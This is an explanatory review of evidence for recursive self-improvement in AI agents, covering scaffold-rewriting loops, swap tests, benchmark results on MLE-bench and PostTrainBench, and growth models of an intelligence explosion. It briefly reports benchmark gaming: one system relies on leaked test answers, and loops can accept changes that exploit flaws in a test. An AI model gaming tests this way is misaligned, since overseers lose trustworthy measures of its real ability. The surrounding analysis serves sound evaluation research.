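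When the methods had no access to the tasks' unit tests, the original scaffold solved 68.2% of tasks in one attempt, and 72.3% when the model made five attempts and submitted the one it rated best. The rewritten scaffold solved 67.4%. GPT-5.4 did especially badly with the rewritten scaffold, falling from 75.3% to 69.7%. This suggests that a model's ratings of its own work are a poor guide for changing a scaffold.

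With access to the unit tests, the rewritten scaffold solved 69.7% of tasks in a single attempt, barely more than the original's 67.6%. The loop solved 79.0% of tasks in at least one of its five attempts. Five independent attempts with the original scaffold solved 82.0%, and five attempts in which the model could read about its previous attempt solved 87.1%. Most of the loop's apparent gain therefore came from making several attempts.

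This comparison somewhat undervalues the loop. A better scaffold remains useful after the search ends, while repeated sampling needs the same compute again for every new task. A scaffold could do worse than sampling at equal compute on the tasks used to develop it and still be worth the compute in the long run if it helps on new tasks. Wang and colleagues found only limited benefits on new tasks.

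Long games were an exception. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, rewriting the scaffold beat repeated refinement by 80% at the same budget. On the games in another benchmark, EdgeBench, the gain was 11%. Long games give frequent feedback and leave plenty of room to improve. But in these experiments the loop adapted the scaffold to the particular game, so the gains don't show that the new design was better in general.

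### Other tasks and other models

A change to a prompt or training signal can pass a held-out test only because the test tasks share features, such as an answer format, with the tasks used to develop it. It can also help only by making up for a weakness specific to one model. If the change still helps on tasks without those shared features and on other base models, that rules out both explanations.

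*SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) separates five degrees of transfer in games: problems the agent has already met, new problems of the same kind, harder ones, other games in the same category, and games in other categories. The results were inconsistent. ACE, the playbook method, improved on new problems in the game Astray but got worse on harder ones. A Hyperagents system that had practised on the game Combat scored 109.2% on the benchmark's improvement measure when tested on another game, Farm, while a system that had practised on Farm itself scored 100.0%. Only five of eight transfers between categories produced a gain.

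Transfer between models matters most for the broad path, in which a laboratory keeps replacing its base model. GEPA's prompts carried over from one model to another, but AIDE²'s final scaffold made no clear difference to the strongest model's performance on MLE-Bench. If improvements don't carry over, the loop has to find new ones for every model.

### Swapping the improver

An improver that never changes can pass all four of these tests by finding changes that last, work on new tasks, justify the resources they use and transfer to other models. AIDE²'s main run produced lasting, general gains with an outer agent that did not change during the run. The remaining test, which Chen and colleagues call a swap test, therefore examines the improver itself. It gives the first improver I₀ and the later improver Iₙ the same budget B to improve the same fresh agent a, then compares the results.

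Δ = S(Iₙ(a, B)) − S(I₀(a, B))

S is the score on held-out tasks. To test the loop that went from 40% to 70% in five rounds, one can give the seed improver and the round-5 improver each a fresh agent that scores 40%. If both raise it to 50%, Δ is zero and there has been no recursive self-improvement. The 70% came from five rounds of useful changes, each found by an improver no better than the original. If the round-5 improver raises the agent to 58% and the seed improver raises it to 50%, the later improver is 8 points better. If the round-5 improver raises it only to 45%, the loop has made its improver worse while improving the agent.

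*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement by whether a retained change affects how the system produces the next improvement. A rising score isn't enough to show this, because later rounds start from a better agent. The next edit may be easier because the tools are better, or harder because the easy gains are gone. The decisive test is to start the original and modified improvers from the same agent, which removes this difference.

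Researchers more often run the whole loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with one that can't. Jenny Zhang and colleagues did this with Hyperagents, and the evolving version won clearly. This shows that letting the improver change helped over the whole run. It doesn't show that the final improver would beat the first one from the same start, because the agent and the improver changed together. The separate experiment in which they moved only the meta agent to a new task comes much closer to testing that. They also ran it on the original DGM, where experienced agents were no better than the initial one at producing improved agents, and both achieved almost no gain.

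Chen and colleagues found that 23 of 26 studies claiming a better improver reported some relevant comparison, but only 4 compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point and with the same budget.

Cost is one likely reason. Researchers need about 800 test tasks for each resulting agent to separate a 55% success rate from a 50% one by two standard errors. Results also depend on which edits an improver happens to try, and averaging out that luck requires repeating the whole improvement process many times. Cost also left AIDE²'s ignition test inconclusive.

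The swap test can also check whether the later improver is better at improving improvers, a question that STOP and Skill∞ left open. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which is about robots, proposes a test for this. The updated improver revises itself twice, once with the knowledge it gained from earlier repairs and once without it. The successor produced with that knowledge must outperform both the other successor and the improver that made them.

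### A million ideas

The 2023 plan for self-improvement depended on testing millions of ideas, about 0.1% of which would work. One commenter on *Will GPT-5 be able to self-improve?* pointed out that, with so few good ideas, even a slightly imperfect test would let through more bad ideas than good ones.

Suppose that 1,000 of a million ideas are good, and that a test catches 80% of good ideas and wrongly passes 1% of bad ones. Then 800 good ideas pass, along with 9,990 of the 999,000 bad ones. Only about 7% of the 10,790 ideas that pass are good.

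A second, independent test with the same error rates passes 640 of the 800 good ideas and about 100 of the bad ones, so about 87% of the remaining ideas are good. In general, each independent test multiplies the odds that an idea is good by the ratio of the two pass rates:

odds after n tests = (1/999) × (0.80/0.01)ⁿ

The second test can also be much more thorough because it covers only 10,790 ideas. It could use about 90 times as many resources per idea as the first test for the same total. The staged training runs in the 2023 plan used this principle.

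The second test needs to be independent of the first. Rerunning the same test with new random numbers removes ideas that passed by luck, but not those that exploit a flaw in the test. In a training experiment, for example, a leak of answers into the test data would favour the same bad ideas every time. If half of the 9,990 bad survivors exploit a flaw that both tests share, about 5,000 of them pass again, and only about 11% of the final survivors are good.

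Large effects, which Helm-Burger expected to see even in tiny models, make a test more accurate. But if only 0.1% of ideas are good, a good idea must be about 1,000 times as likely as a bad one to pass a single test for even half of the passing ideas to be good.

Errors do more harm inside a loop than in a one-off search. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single false acceptance, where the loop accepts a change that is not a real improvement, can derail the rest of a run. Chen and colleagues describe REUSE, a method by Sun and colleagues that uses stricter rules to limit false acceptances. In the REUSE experiments, the share of false acceptances was zero, compared with as much as 20.7% under existing methods.

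### What checking costs

More checking means higher bills. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured how much of an agent's computing cost goes into improving it. Their "RSI Tax" is the number of tokens spent on producing and testing updates, including the updates that the system rejects:

total tokens = tokens for doing tasks + RSI Tax

The agents worked through 105 software-repository tasks and 89 terminal tasks in sequence, once with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and once with GPT-6 Luna. Each task's score came from the agent's first attempt, before the loop could learn from it. Meta-Harness rewrites the agent's control code, EvoSkill develops reusable skills, ReasoningBank stores written lessons, and RRSI edits the scaffold while discouraging changes that suit only one benchmark.

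The researchers also tried a very simple method. After every four tasks, the model reads excerpts from recent failures and revises one note of at most 2,048 tokens, which it then sees on later tasks. The method does not check whether the new note is better than the old one. The table shows accuracy averaged over the two models and two sets of tasks, and the total number of tokens.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Total tokens (millions) | Share of RSI Tax spent on checking |
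|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 54.5 | 932 | – |
| Simple note | 59.2 | 951 | none |
| ReasoningBank | 53.6 | 996 | none |
| Meta-Harness | 57.1 | 2,553 | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | 55.4 | 3,036 | 78.1% |
| RRSI | 55.0 | 2,727 | 93.6% |

The simple note matched or beat the other three methods in every setting and used 65.6% to 71.0% fewer tokens on average. The instructions for writing the note never change, so this method is ordinary prompt tuning. A loop described as recursive should at least outperform it.

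The differences in accuracy are less certain than the differences in token use. DeepSeek solved 51 of 105 repository tasks with the note and 48 with Meta-Harness, a gap that could easily be chance. Yitong Zhang and colleagues also ran the terminal tasks in only one order. Some of the token use comes from how they adapted the methods. EvoSkill originally used a fixed set of tasks for checking, but here it had to re-test its old versions whenever the set changed. On the terminal tasks with DeepSeek, this took 497 million tokens, compared with 182 million for doing the tasks.

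A longer sequence of tasks might also favour methods with a high RSI Tax. In the same setting, Meta-Harness used about 0.34 million fewer tokens per task than the simple note, but its RSI Tax was 578 million tokens. If that saving continued and no more updates were necessary, Meta-Harness would need about 1,700 tasks to offset the tax, and the experiment had 89.

In the four methods other than the simple note, between 24% and 64% of the RSI Tax also went on changes that no later task used, partly because the loop had rejected them. Not all of this money was wasted, since a failed idea can guide the next one.

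### What AutoGPT's failure showed

People can also read too much or too little into a failure. Helm-Burger's post originally claimed that the failure of AutoGPT and BabyAGI was no evidence that a serious attempt at self-improvement would fail. A commenter, faul_sname, objected that if so, their success couldn't have been evidence that such an attempt would work.

Another commenter, awg, defended Helm-Burger with an analogy. A glider soon has to land, but that needn't make anyone doubt that fixed-wing flight can work, because the glider lacks only an engine and a propeller. AutoGPT might likewise lack one component. faul_sname replied that someone who had never seen a glider would give it some chance of flying a long way. Since a long flight would raise that person's confidence in fixed-wing flight, a short one must lower it at least a little. This principle, conservation of expected evidence,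 follows from the rules of probability:

P(H) = P(H | success) × P(success) + P(H | failure) × P(failure)

In faul_sname's example, there is a 10% chance that self-improvement is so easy that a crude program would achieve it. The example implies a 60% chance that self-improvement is practical but harder, and a 30% chance that it is impractical. If the crude program fails, the probability that self-improvement is practical falls from 70% to 67%.

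A third participant, JBlack, thought 10% was far too high and suggested less than 0.01%, given what was already known about GPT-4's strengths and weaknesses. Helm-Burger agreed. With that estimate, failure would lower the probability from the same 70% by only about 0.003 percentage points. faul_sname considered JBlack's estimate badly overconfident, because it implies being wrong only once in 10,000 such predictions. faul_sname argued that simple methods often work, and that much of what humans can do comes from accumulating tricks and passing them on rather than from greater individual intelligence, so a crude program that let a model do the same might have been enough.

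faul_sname was right about the logic, and Helm-Burger changed the wording to "nearly not at all". But the size of the update depends on how likely success was beforehand, and on that they never agreed. Helm-Burger also had a list of experiments whose results would be evidence against near-term self-improvement, but would not discuss it for safety reasons, so readers couldn't tell which failures would count.

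The swap test is fairer to both sides. Anyone who expects a loop to improve its own improver should expect the later improver to win, so if it clearly lost in a large enough test, that would be evidence against the loop. Hu's finding that prompt optimisers with memory did no better on AppWorld is more informative than AutoGPT's failure, because Hu designed the experiment to detect this kind of learning.

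### Published criteria and levels

In a September 2026 survey, Wu and colleagues distinguish between gains on tasks, capabilities that the system retains, and better procedures for producing updates. They conclude that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but that nobody has yet shown reliably accelerating self-improvement. For a system to count as self-improving, Chen and colleagues also require that the gains recur when someone reruns the loop.

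*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an older three-level scale by Roman Yampolskiy. Self-modification is any change to a system's own code, useful or not. Weak recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method, and the gains eventually shrink. Strong recursive self-improvement also improves the system's ability to improve itself. The swap test checks for the main difference between the weak and strong levels.

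Duan and colleagues divide self-improvement into five levels, from carrying out improvements to improving the improvement process. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) claims only the first three levels for its robot-control loop, and counts a gain as self-improvement only when it can be compared with a control condition.

Weco published its own scale, *4 Levels of Recursive Self-Improvement*, on 10 July 2026, according to iCompaas. Four days later, it announced AIDE² as the first evidence of recursive self-improvement. The technology site Noqta reports that AIDE² is at Level 1, "Net Positive", on Weco's scale, which is a modest rating given that announcement.

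Other scales rank systems by which part they change. The Chinese overview *递归自我改进：AI 已经走到了哪一步？* (2026), on the site Huxiu, puts scaffold changes at L2, changes to a model's weights or training at L3, and full recursive self-improvement at L4. This places AIDE² at L2 and makes the model that edited its own weights early evidence of L3. The higher level reflects a deeper change but doesn't indicate better evidence of recursion. Fan and colleagues never tested whether the edited model was better at making further edits, whereas Srikanth and colleagues did test their agent as an improver, though the result was unclear. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) also points out that weights, memory and code don't correspond to fixed levels of evidence.

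### The main systems against the tests

No system in the table passes all five tests, and almost none was compared with repeated sampling. "Not tested" means the experiments described so far did not include the test. "Fixed" means the improver doesn't change, so there is no later version to compare with the first.

| System | Change lasts | Gain on held-out tasks | Beats repeated sampling at equal cost | Transfers to other tasks or models | Later improver beats the first |
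|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Yes, to another model | Fixed |
| ACE | Yes | Yes, given good feedback | Not tested | Mixed | Fixed; no reliable gain in Hu's learning versions |
| Promptbreeder | Yes | Yes | Compared only with prompts made without evolution | Not tested | Not tested; small gain over a frozen version |
| AHE | Yes | Limited | No, except in long games | Mixed | Fixed |
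| STOP | Yes | Yes, with GPT-4 | Not tested | Yes, to other tasks | Yes, at improving ordinary programs |
| SICA | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| DGM | Yes | Yes, in coding | Not tested | Not outside coding | No, on a new kind of task |
| Hyperagents | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Mixed | Yes, but the first had almost no guidance |
| AIDE² | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Yes for tasks, mixed for models | Inconclusive |
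| Skill∞ | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Mixed across fields | Yes, at improving ordinary skills |
| Multi-agent training (Lee and colleagues) | Yes | Mixed | Not tested | Mixed | Partly; the test included training tasks |
| Self-edited weights (Fan and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

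## How close are current systems to a human machine-learning engineer?

The meaning of "human-level" depends on which engineer, what work and how much time. A system could match the median engineer but not the best, or keep up for an afternoon but fall behind over three months. It could also do well on tasks that come with data and a scoring rule, but fail at work where it must first find out why a training run went wrong. The main benchmarks use set tasks that last from a few hours to a day or so, so they are good evidence about only part of an engineer's work.

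### Kaggle competitions

MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in October 2024, consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions. An agent receives the problem description and the data, usually has 24 hours, and submits a file of predictions. A program scores the file and finds where it would have ranked on the human leaderboard. According to *MLEvolve* (2026), engineers picked the competitions from 586 candidates. An experienced engineer could solve 22 of the 75 in under two hours each and 38 in two to ten hours each, and the other 15 would take longer. Researchers often run only the 22 short ones, called MLE-bench Lite, to save money.

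The usual measure is the share of competitions in which the agent would have won a medal. Winning a medal takes much more than beating the median entrant. In competitions with at least 250 teams, Kaggle gives gold to the top 10 places plus 0.2% of the teams (*MLE-World*, 2026), so only 12 teams out of 1,000 get gold. But Kaggle's entrants are not a sample of professional engineers. Some are experts who spent months on one competition, and others tried a single idea and left.

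The table shows some of the results on the leaderboard of OpenAI's *MLE-Bench* as it stood in April 2026.

| System | Model | Date | Medals, all 75 (%) | Medals, 15 longest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | October 2024 | 17.1 | 11.7 |
| AIRA-dojo | o3 | May 2025 | 31.6 | 21.7 |
| Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 43.6 | 33.3 |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | December 2025 | 59.6 | 40.0 |
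| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 61.3 | 42.2 |
| Disarray | Four models together | February 2026 | 77.8 | 71.1 |

Disarray's developers acknowledge that it uses leaked test answers, so 61.3% is the best result without known leakage. Several competitions have such leaks. In one about requests for free pizza, a field in the data reveals the outcome. *ScienceFlow* (August 2026) reported medals on 54 of the 75 competitions, or 72%, but it counted a competition if any of three runs won a medal. A system with an even chance of a medal in each run would be credited with one in 87.5% of competitions, so the 72% doesn't belong in the table.

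Medal counts are also noisy. In *MLE-World*'s experiments, one competition accounted for 17 of 31 gold medals. The standard AIDE agent won gold in 11.8% of runs, compared with 5.9% for a variant called Fusion, but Fusion submitted valid predictions more often and its average rank was 10.4 percentile points higher.

MLE-bench doesn't test whether a system can choose a problem, collect the data, decide what counts as success or keep a model running after the competition. Its comparison with people is approximate because Kaggle doesn't release its hidden test sets and OpenAI had to make new ones from the public training data.

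### Equal time for people and agents

Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024) designed *RE-Bench* for a more direct comparison. Human experts and agents work on the same seven research-engineering problems, with the same computing environment and time limit. When both had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts made better use of extra time, scoring slightly higher at eight hours and about twice as high when both had 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts.

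Those agents used models from 2024, so the figures are out of date, but they show why the time limit matters. An agent can try many ideas in two hours, while a person may still be reading the code. Speed was not the only advantage on one problem, writing a faster kernel. AIDE, Weco's predecessor to AIDE², produced a better solution than any of nine human experts, according to a summary of *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025).

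METR, the research organisation behind RE-Bench, also measures how long a task a model can complete. It records how long skilled people take on each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon h is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

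A model with a 16-hour horizon is dependable only on shorter tasks. If β is 1, for instance, it reaches 90% success only on tasks that take a person less than about 1.8 hours. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and an automatic score. The people METR timed spent much of their time getting to know the task, so an engineer who has worked on the same system for a year may be much faster.

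### Training another model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the broad path, in which AI helps to train the next AI. It gives an agent a small language model that has only had its initial training on text. The agent has ten hours and one high-end graphics processor (GPU) to make the model as good as possible at one benchmark, such as school mathematics or calling software functions. It has to find its own data and choose its own method, and it may not train on the test questions or submit a different model.

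In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma-3-4B to write short Python programs. It collected about 203,000 examples, filtered out any that resembled the test, and started a training run, which hit a time limit after nearly six hours with 38% complete. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed a missing file, and the small model scored 28.7% on the test. A last run with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%, up from zero before training. The job took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model use. A careful engineer would have timed a short run first, but the agent recovered competently.

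The overall score covers four small models and seven benchmarks, with each benchmark weighted like this:

w = 1 / (score of the official models − score of the untrained models)

The official models are the versions that companies such as Google post-trained themselves. A benchmark where this post-training added 20 points counts four times as much as one where it added 80.

In March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's coding scaffold Claude Code, scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the official ones. Much of that gain may have come from eliciting abilities the models already had, since the untrained models reached 18.1% with only a few worked examples in the prompt. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* gives 27.9% for the best agent.

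Later agents did much better. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's scaffold Codex, raised the score of one of the small models, Qwen3-4B, from 4.5% to 36.5%. The official version scored 44.8%, so the agent closed about 79% of the gap. The best agent in March closed about 36% across all four models. Part of the difference may come from comparing one model with four.

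The results behind the average vary widely by benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol's version of Qwen3-4B beat the official one at function calling, 93.5% to 84.0%, but scored 13.6% on creative writing, where the official version scored 49.2%. Rank and colleagues had already seen agents win at function calling, and they point out that each side has an unfair advantage. Official post-training can take thousands of GPU-hours, compared with the agent's ten, but it has to produce one model that is good at everything, while the agent trains a separate model for each benchmark.

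### What Frontis-MA1 gained from training and from search

Most systems on these leaderboards put an existing model into a scaffold that people designed. Junlin Yang, Che Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontis-MA1*, changed both the weights and the scaffold and measured the effect of each separately. They started with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion weights, and trained it on four operations: writing a first program for a task ("draft"), raising a working program's score ("improve"), repairing a program that fails ("debug"), and combining two programs ("crossover").

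The researchers built 5,758 training tasks from Kaggle and earlier papers, leaving out competitions in MLE-bench. The model first learned from programs that had scored well. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for new programs according to how well they ran.

At test time, the trained model carries out the operations, and a search program written by people decides which operation to use and which earlier program to start from. The search gives each earlier program i a utility, and prefers programs with a higher one:

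Uᵢ = sᵢ + 0.6 Δᵢ + 0.3 νᵢ

P(i) = exp(Uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Uⱼ/τ)

Here s is the program's score, Δ is how much it improved on the program it came from, and ν is how unusual its method is. The setting τ controls how strongly selection favours high utilities. In a competition to recognise the calls of right whales, one program ranked sixth by score but had improved the most. Including Δ and ν raised its chance of selection from 10.5% to 17.1%. The search picked it and improved it further, and the new version narrowly took the lead.

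Junlin Yang and colleagues tested the system on MLE-bench Lite with 12 hours per task and one consumer graphics card. Each percentage is based on 66 attempts, three at each of 22 tasks.

| Model | Search program | Medals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | OpenMLE-Evo | 39.4 |
| After training | AIRA-Evo, an earlier design | 53.0 |
| After training | OpenMLE-Evo | 60.6 |
| After training | OpenMLE-Evo-Max | 71.2 |

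Training the model added 21.2 points, or 14 medals, with the same search program. With the trained model, replacing the earlier search design added 7.6 points, or five medals, and the "Max" version added seven more medals. Max runs several searches in parallel on the same total computing budget. It also gives the model general advice drawn from public Kaggle material, so some of its gain may come from what human competitors had already worked out. The training gain is the best supported of these results, because a second model with 30 billion weights improved by a similar amount, from 34.8% to 53.0%.

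The small model scored 71.2%, about one medal short of GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Kimi K3 in Claude Code, which both scored 72.7%. Kimi K3 has 80 times as many weights as the small model. The small model was further behind on NatureBench Lite, which has ten scientific tasks, each with a published result to match. Before training, Qwen3.6 matched two of these results with the earlier search program and five with the new one. After training, it matched seven. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 matched all ten in general-purpose scaffolds.

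Junlin Yang and colleagues don't claim to have achieved recursive self-improvement. Their search program stays largely fixed. They also note that a program's score doesn't show whether a line of research is promising or worth more computing time, so their model has learned to improve solutions more than to judge ideas.

### What the laboratories report, and an outside test

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small language model on ordinary processors, and asks it to make the code faster. Anthropic reports that the speed-up grew from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It estimates that a person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up. These results are hard to dispute because running the code shows how fast it is, but a 52-times speed-up also means that the starting code had a lot of room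 for improvement.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. A system that needs help this often is still useful, but it is a long way from an engineer who can take over a project. OpenAI also advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol's 81-page system card doesn't mention this.

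Kirgis and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on two open research questions, each the central question of a paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. One was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when the input to a model for tables of data doesn't fit the model's assumptions. Claude had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use and a separate GPU budget. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

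The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and then concluded that no useful signal existed. But the agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, got crashing GPU machines working again and produced complete papers. The only technical fault that people had to fix was a bug in the scaffold. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their collaborators beforehand, and 9 of 11 expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

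The agents failed mostly through poor judgment. The agent working on the personas question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The agent working on the other question rejected six approaches within 14 hours and spent the remaining time on a paper about why such approaches don't work. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. An AI reviewer read their drafts about fifteen times and never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

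Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. The resulting paper had similar faults.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team couldn't test Anthropic's Fable 5 because the company limits that model's work on frontier AI research. Still, the reviewers' complaints were specific, and a different model in a different scaffold made similar mistakes.

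Some of these failures are failures of engineering, not just research. Choosing which question to study is a separate job, and the agents didn't have to do it. But engineers do have to plan a budget, notice that an approach is failing and start again while there is time. A Kaggle competition tests these skills only lightly, since a new score arrives after every attempt.

### Model or scaffold?

A model that rewrites its own scaffold might improve a lot if scaffolds produced most of the progress on set tasks, but the narrow path looks less promising if better models produced it. To compare the two effects, the table holds either the model or the scaffold fixed and varies the other. The medal rates come from OpenAI's leaderboard, which covers all 75 competitions, and from the *Frontis-MA1* experiments, which cover the 22 in Lite.

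| Held fixed | Varied | Medals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE scaffold (75 tasks) | Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o1-preview | 3.3, 7.6, 8.6, 17.1 |
| GPT-4o (75 tasks) | MLAB, OpenHands, AIDE | 1.6, 4.9, 8.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (75 tasks) | Famou-Agent, Famou-Agent 2.0 | 43.6, 59.6 |
| OpenMLE-Evo search (Lite) | Step-3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 | 27.3, 54.5, 66.7 |
| GLM-5.2 (Lite) | Claude Code, OpenMLE-Evo, OpenMLE-Evo-Max | 59.1, 62.1, 66.7 |

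In 2024, the choice of model and scaffold each made about a fivefold difference. The most striking scaffold result is Famou-Agent's. Its score rose by 16 points in eleven weeks, and its developers list the same model and 24-hour limit for both versions. That took Gemini 2.5 Pro to within 2 points of the best result with its successor. The developers haven't released the code, though, and anyone who builds a scaffold for MLE-bench knows which competitions are in the test, so some of the 16 points may not carry over to new competitions.

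A scaffold can also lower a model's score. On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold but only 7.7% in the open-source OpenCode, barely more than the small models score without training. Claude Opus 4.5 did equally well in OpenCode and Claude Code. A large gain from a new scaffold may therefore only mean that the old one suited the model badly.

Specialised scaffolds seem to help less now that general ones are good. Jiang and colleagues found that o1-preview won medals on 7.6% of MLE-bench Lite tasks by itself and 36.4% in the AIDE scaffold. In 2026, Junlin Yang and colleagues found that switching from Claude Code or Codex to the standard OpenMLE-Evo search added 3 to 8 points for the four models they tested. With that search, GLM-5.2 won more medals but beat a smaller share of human entrants on average (71% instead of 79%). GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher in plain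 Codex than any model did in the standard search.

Smaller models still gain more from specialized scaffolds. In *MLExpert* (2026), Nex-N2.5-mini won medals on 47.0% of the Lite tasks in a scaffold built for machine learning and on 36.4% in Claude Code. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes how several groups have also raised PostTrainBench scores by giving agents a fixed workflow or a shared store of data. RSI-Dojo instead generates practice tasks to train the skill into the model's weights. Frontis-MA1 also got its largest gain from training its weights.

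People designed nearly all the scaffolds in these comparisons. The results show that better scaffolds exist for a given model, but on the narrow path the model would have to find them itself. Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to study the failures in their pilot runs and fix their scaffold. The model made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none of them seemed to address the main problems.

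### Can a better wrapper be enough?

After AutoGPT appeared in 2023, some people argued that no wrapper, meaning a scaffold around a fixed model, would ever give that model transformative ability. On this view, any thinking a language model does happens inside the weights as it computes each token, and the text a wrapper passes between steps is a much weaker kind of thought. They also argued that a model with general intelligence would work out how to use even a crude wrapper, so if the first simple attempt fails, the model lacks something that no wrapper can add. If larger models keep failing in the same way, the whole design probably can't reach transformative ability.

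In the comments on *Will GPT-5 be able to self-improve?*, faul_sname argued that a crude program might be enough if it let a model accumulate techniques, as humans have. People reached the Americas more than 20,000 years ago, and agriculture is only about 10,000 years old, yet advanced farming civilisations arose there too. A genetic change can't easily explain this, since the populations had separated long before. faul_sname would have been only slightly surprised if a simple script that let a model call copies of itself had made it as coherent as a person of similar ability.

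Some recent systems do accumulate techniques. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) describes an agent that saves skills from its competition attempts and reuses them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it won medals in 17 of the 22 Lite competitions (77.3%), ten of them gold. The same model won medals in 54.5% when Junlin Yang and colleagues tested it in Claude Code. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the skill-collecting agent had a more powerful graphics card and its result comes from a campaign in several phases. ML-Master 2.0, the system in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026), first gathered lessons from 407 other Kaggle competitions. It then won medals in 56.4% of all 75 benchmark competitions with an open DeepSeek model.

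These results count against one step of the wrapper argument, because the poor results of o1-preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the first crude scaffold did not show how well they could do. But the argument's conclusion could still be true, since winning a Kaggle medal requires far less than transformative ability.

The comparison with human history also has a gap. People could usually tell whether a technique worked, for example by whether the crop grew, and agents on Kaggle can tell from their score. Without such a quick and reliable test, current models seem to accumulate much less knowledge. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which Epoch AI, a research organisation, let Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro keep notes on lessons from a complex board game. After 30 games, they were no better at it. The models knew whether they had won, but a single result at the end is little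 help in working out which of many moves was the mistake. An engineer whose training run fails after a week has much the same problem.

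## Would the gains compound or run out?

Suppose that the first round of a loop raises a score by g points, and that each later round adds a fixed fraction k of what the previous round added. If k is below 1, the total gain is:

g + kg + k²g + … = g / (1 − k)

For example, a first gain of 10 points leads to a total gain of 20 points if k is 0.5, and 100 points if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

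Even when k is below 1, the loop amplifies improvements that come from outside it, such as those from new staff or more computers. At k = 0.5, an outside improvement worth 10 points leads to another 5, then 2.5 and so on, for a total of 20. The loop therefore doubles the effect of each outside improvement, but progress soon stops without new ones.

### The growth model

Forecasters often use a continuous version of this idea, which comes from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation:

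dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

A is software efficiency. If A doubles, training a model to a given level of capability takes half as much computing power. dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, and R is the combined research effort of people and AI systems.

λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds things up. It is usually at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the effort only doubles the speed. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once A has quadrupled, the same effort produces half the percentage growth.

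With a constant number of human researchers, percentage growth therefore slows down. AI could change this, because better software lets the same computers do more research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) works through a simple case in which AI does research as well as people can. The amount of AI labour is then R = C × A, where C is the computing power available for research, and the equation becomes:

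dA/dt = C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, C^λ × A^(λ−β). If C stays fixed, this rate rises only if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of A raises the rate by about 7% if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, and lowers it by about 7% if the two values are swapped.

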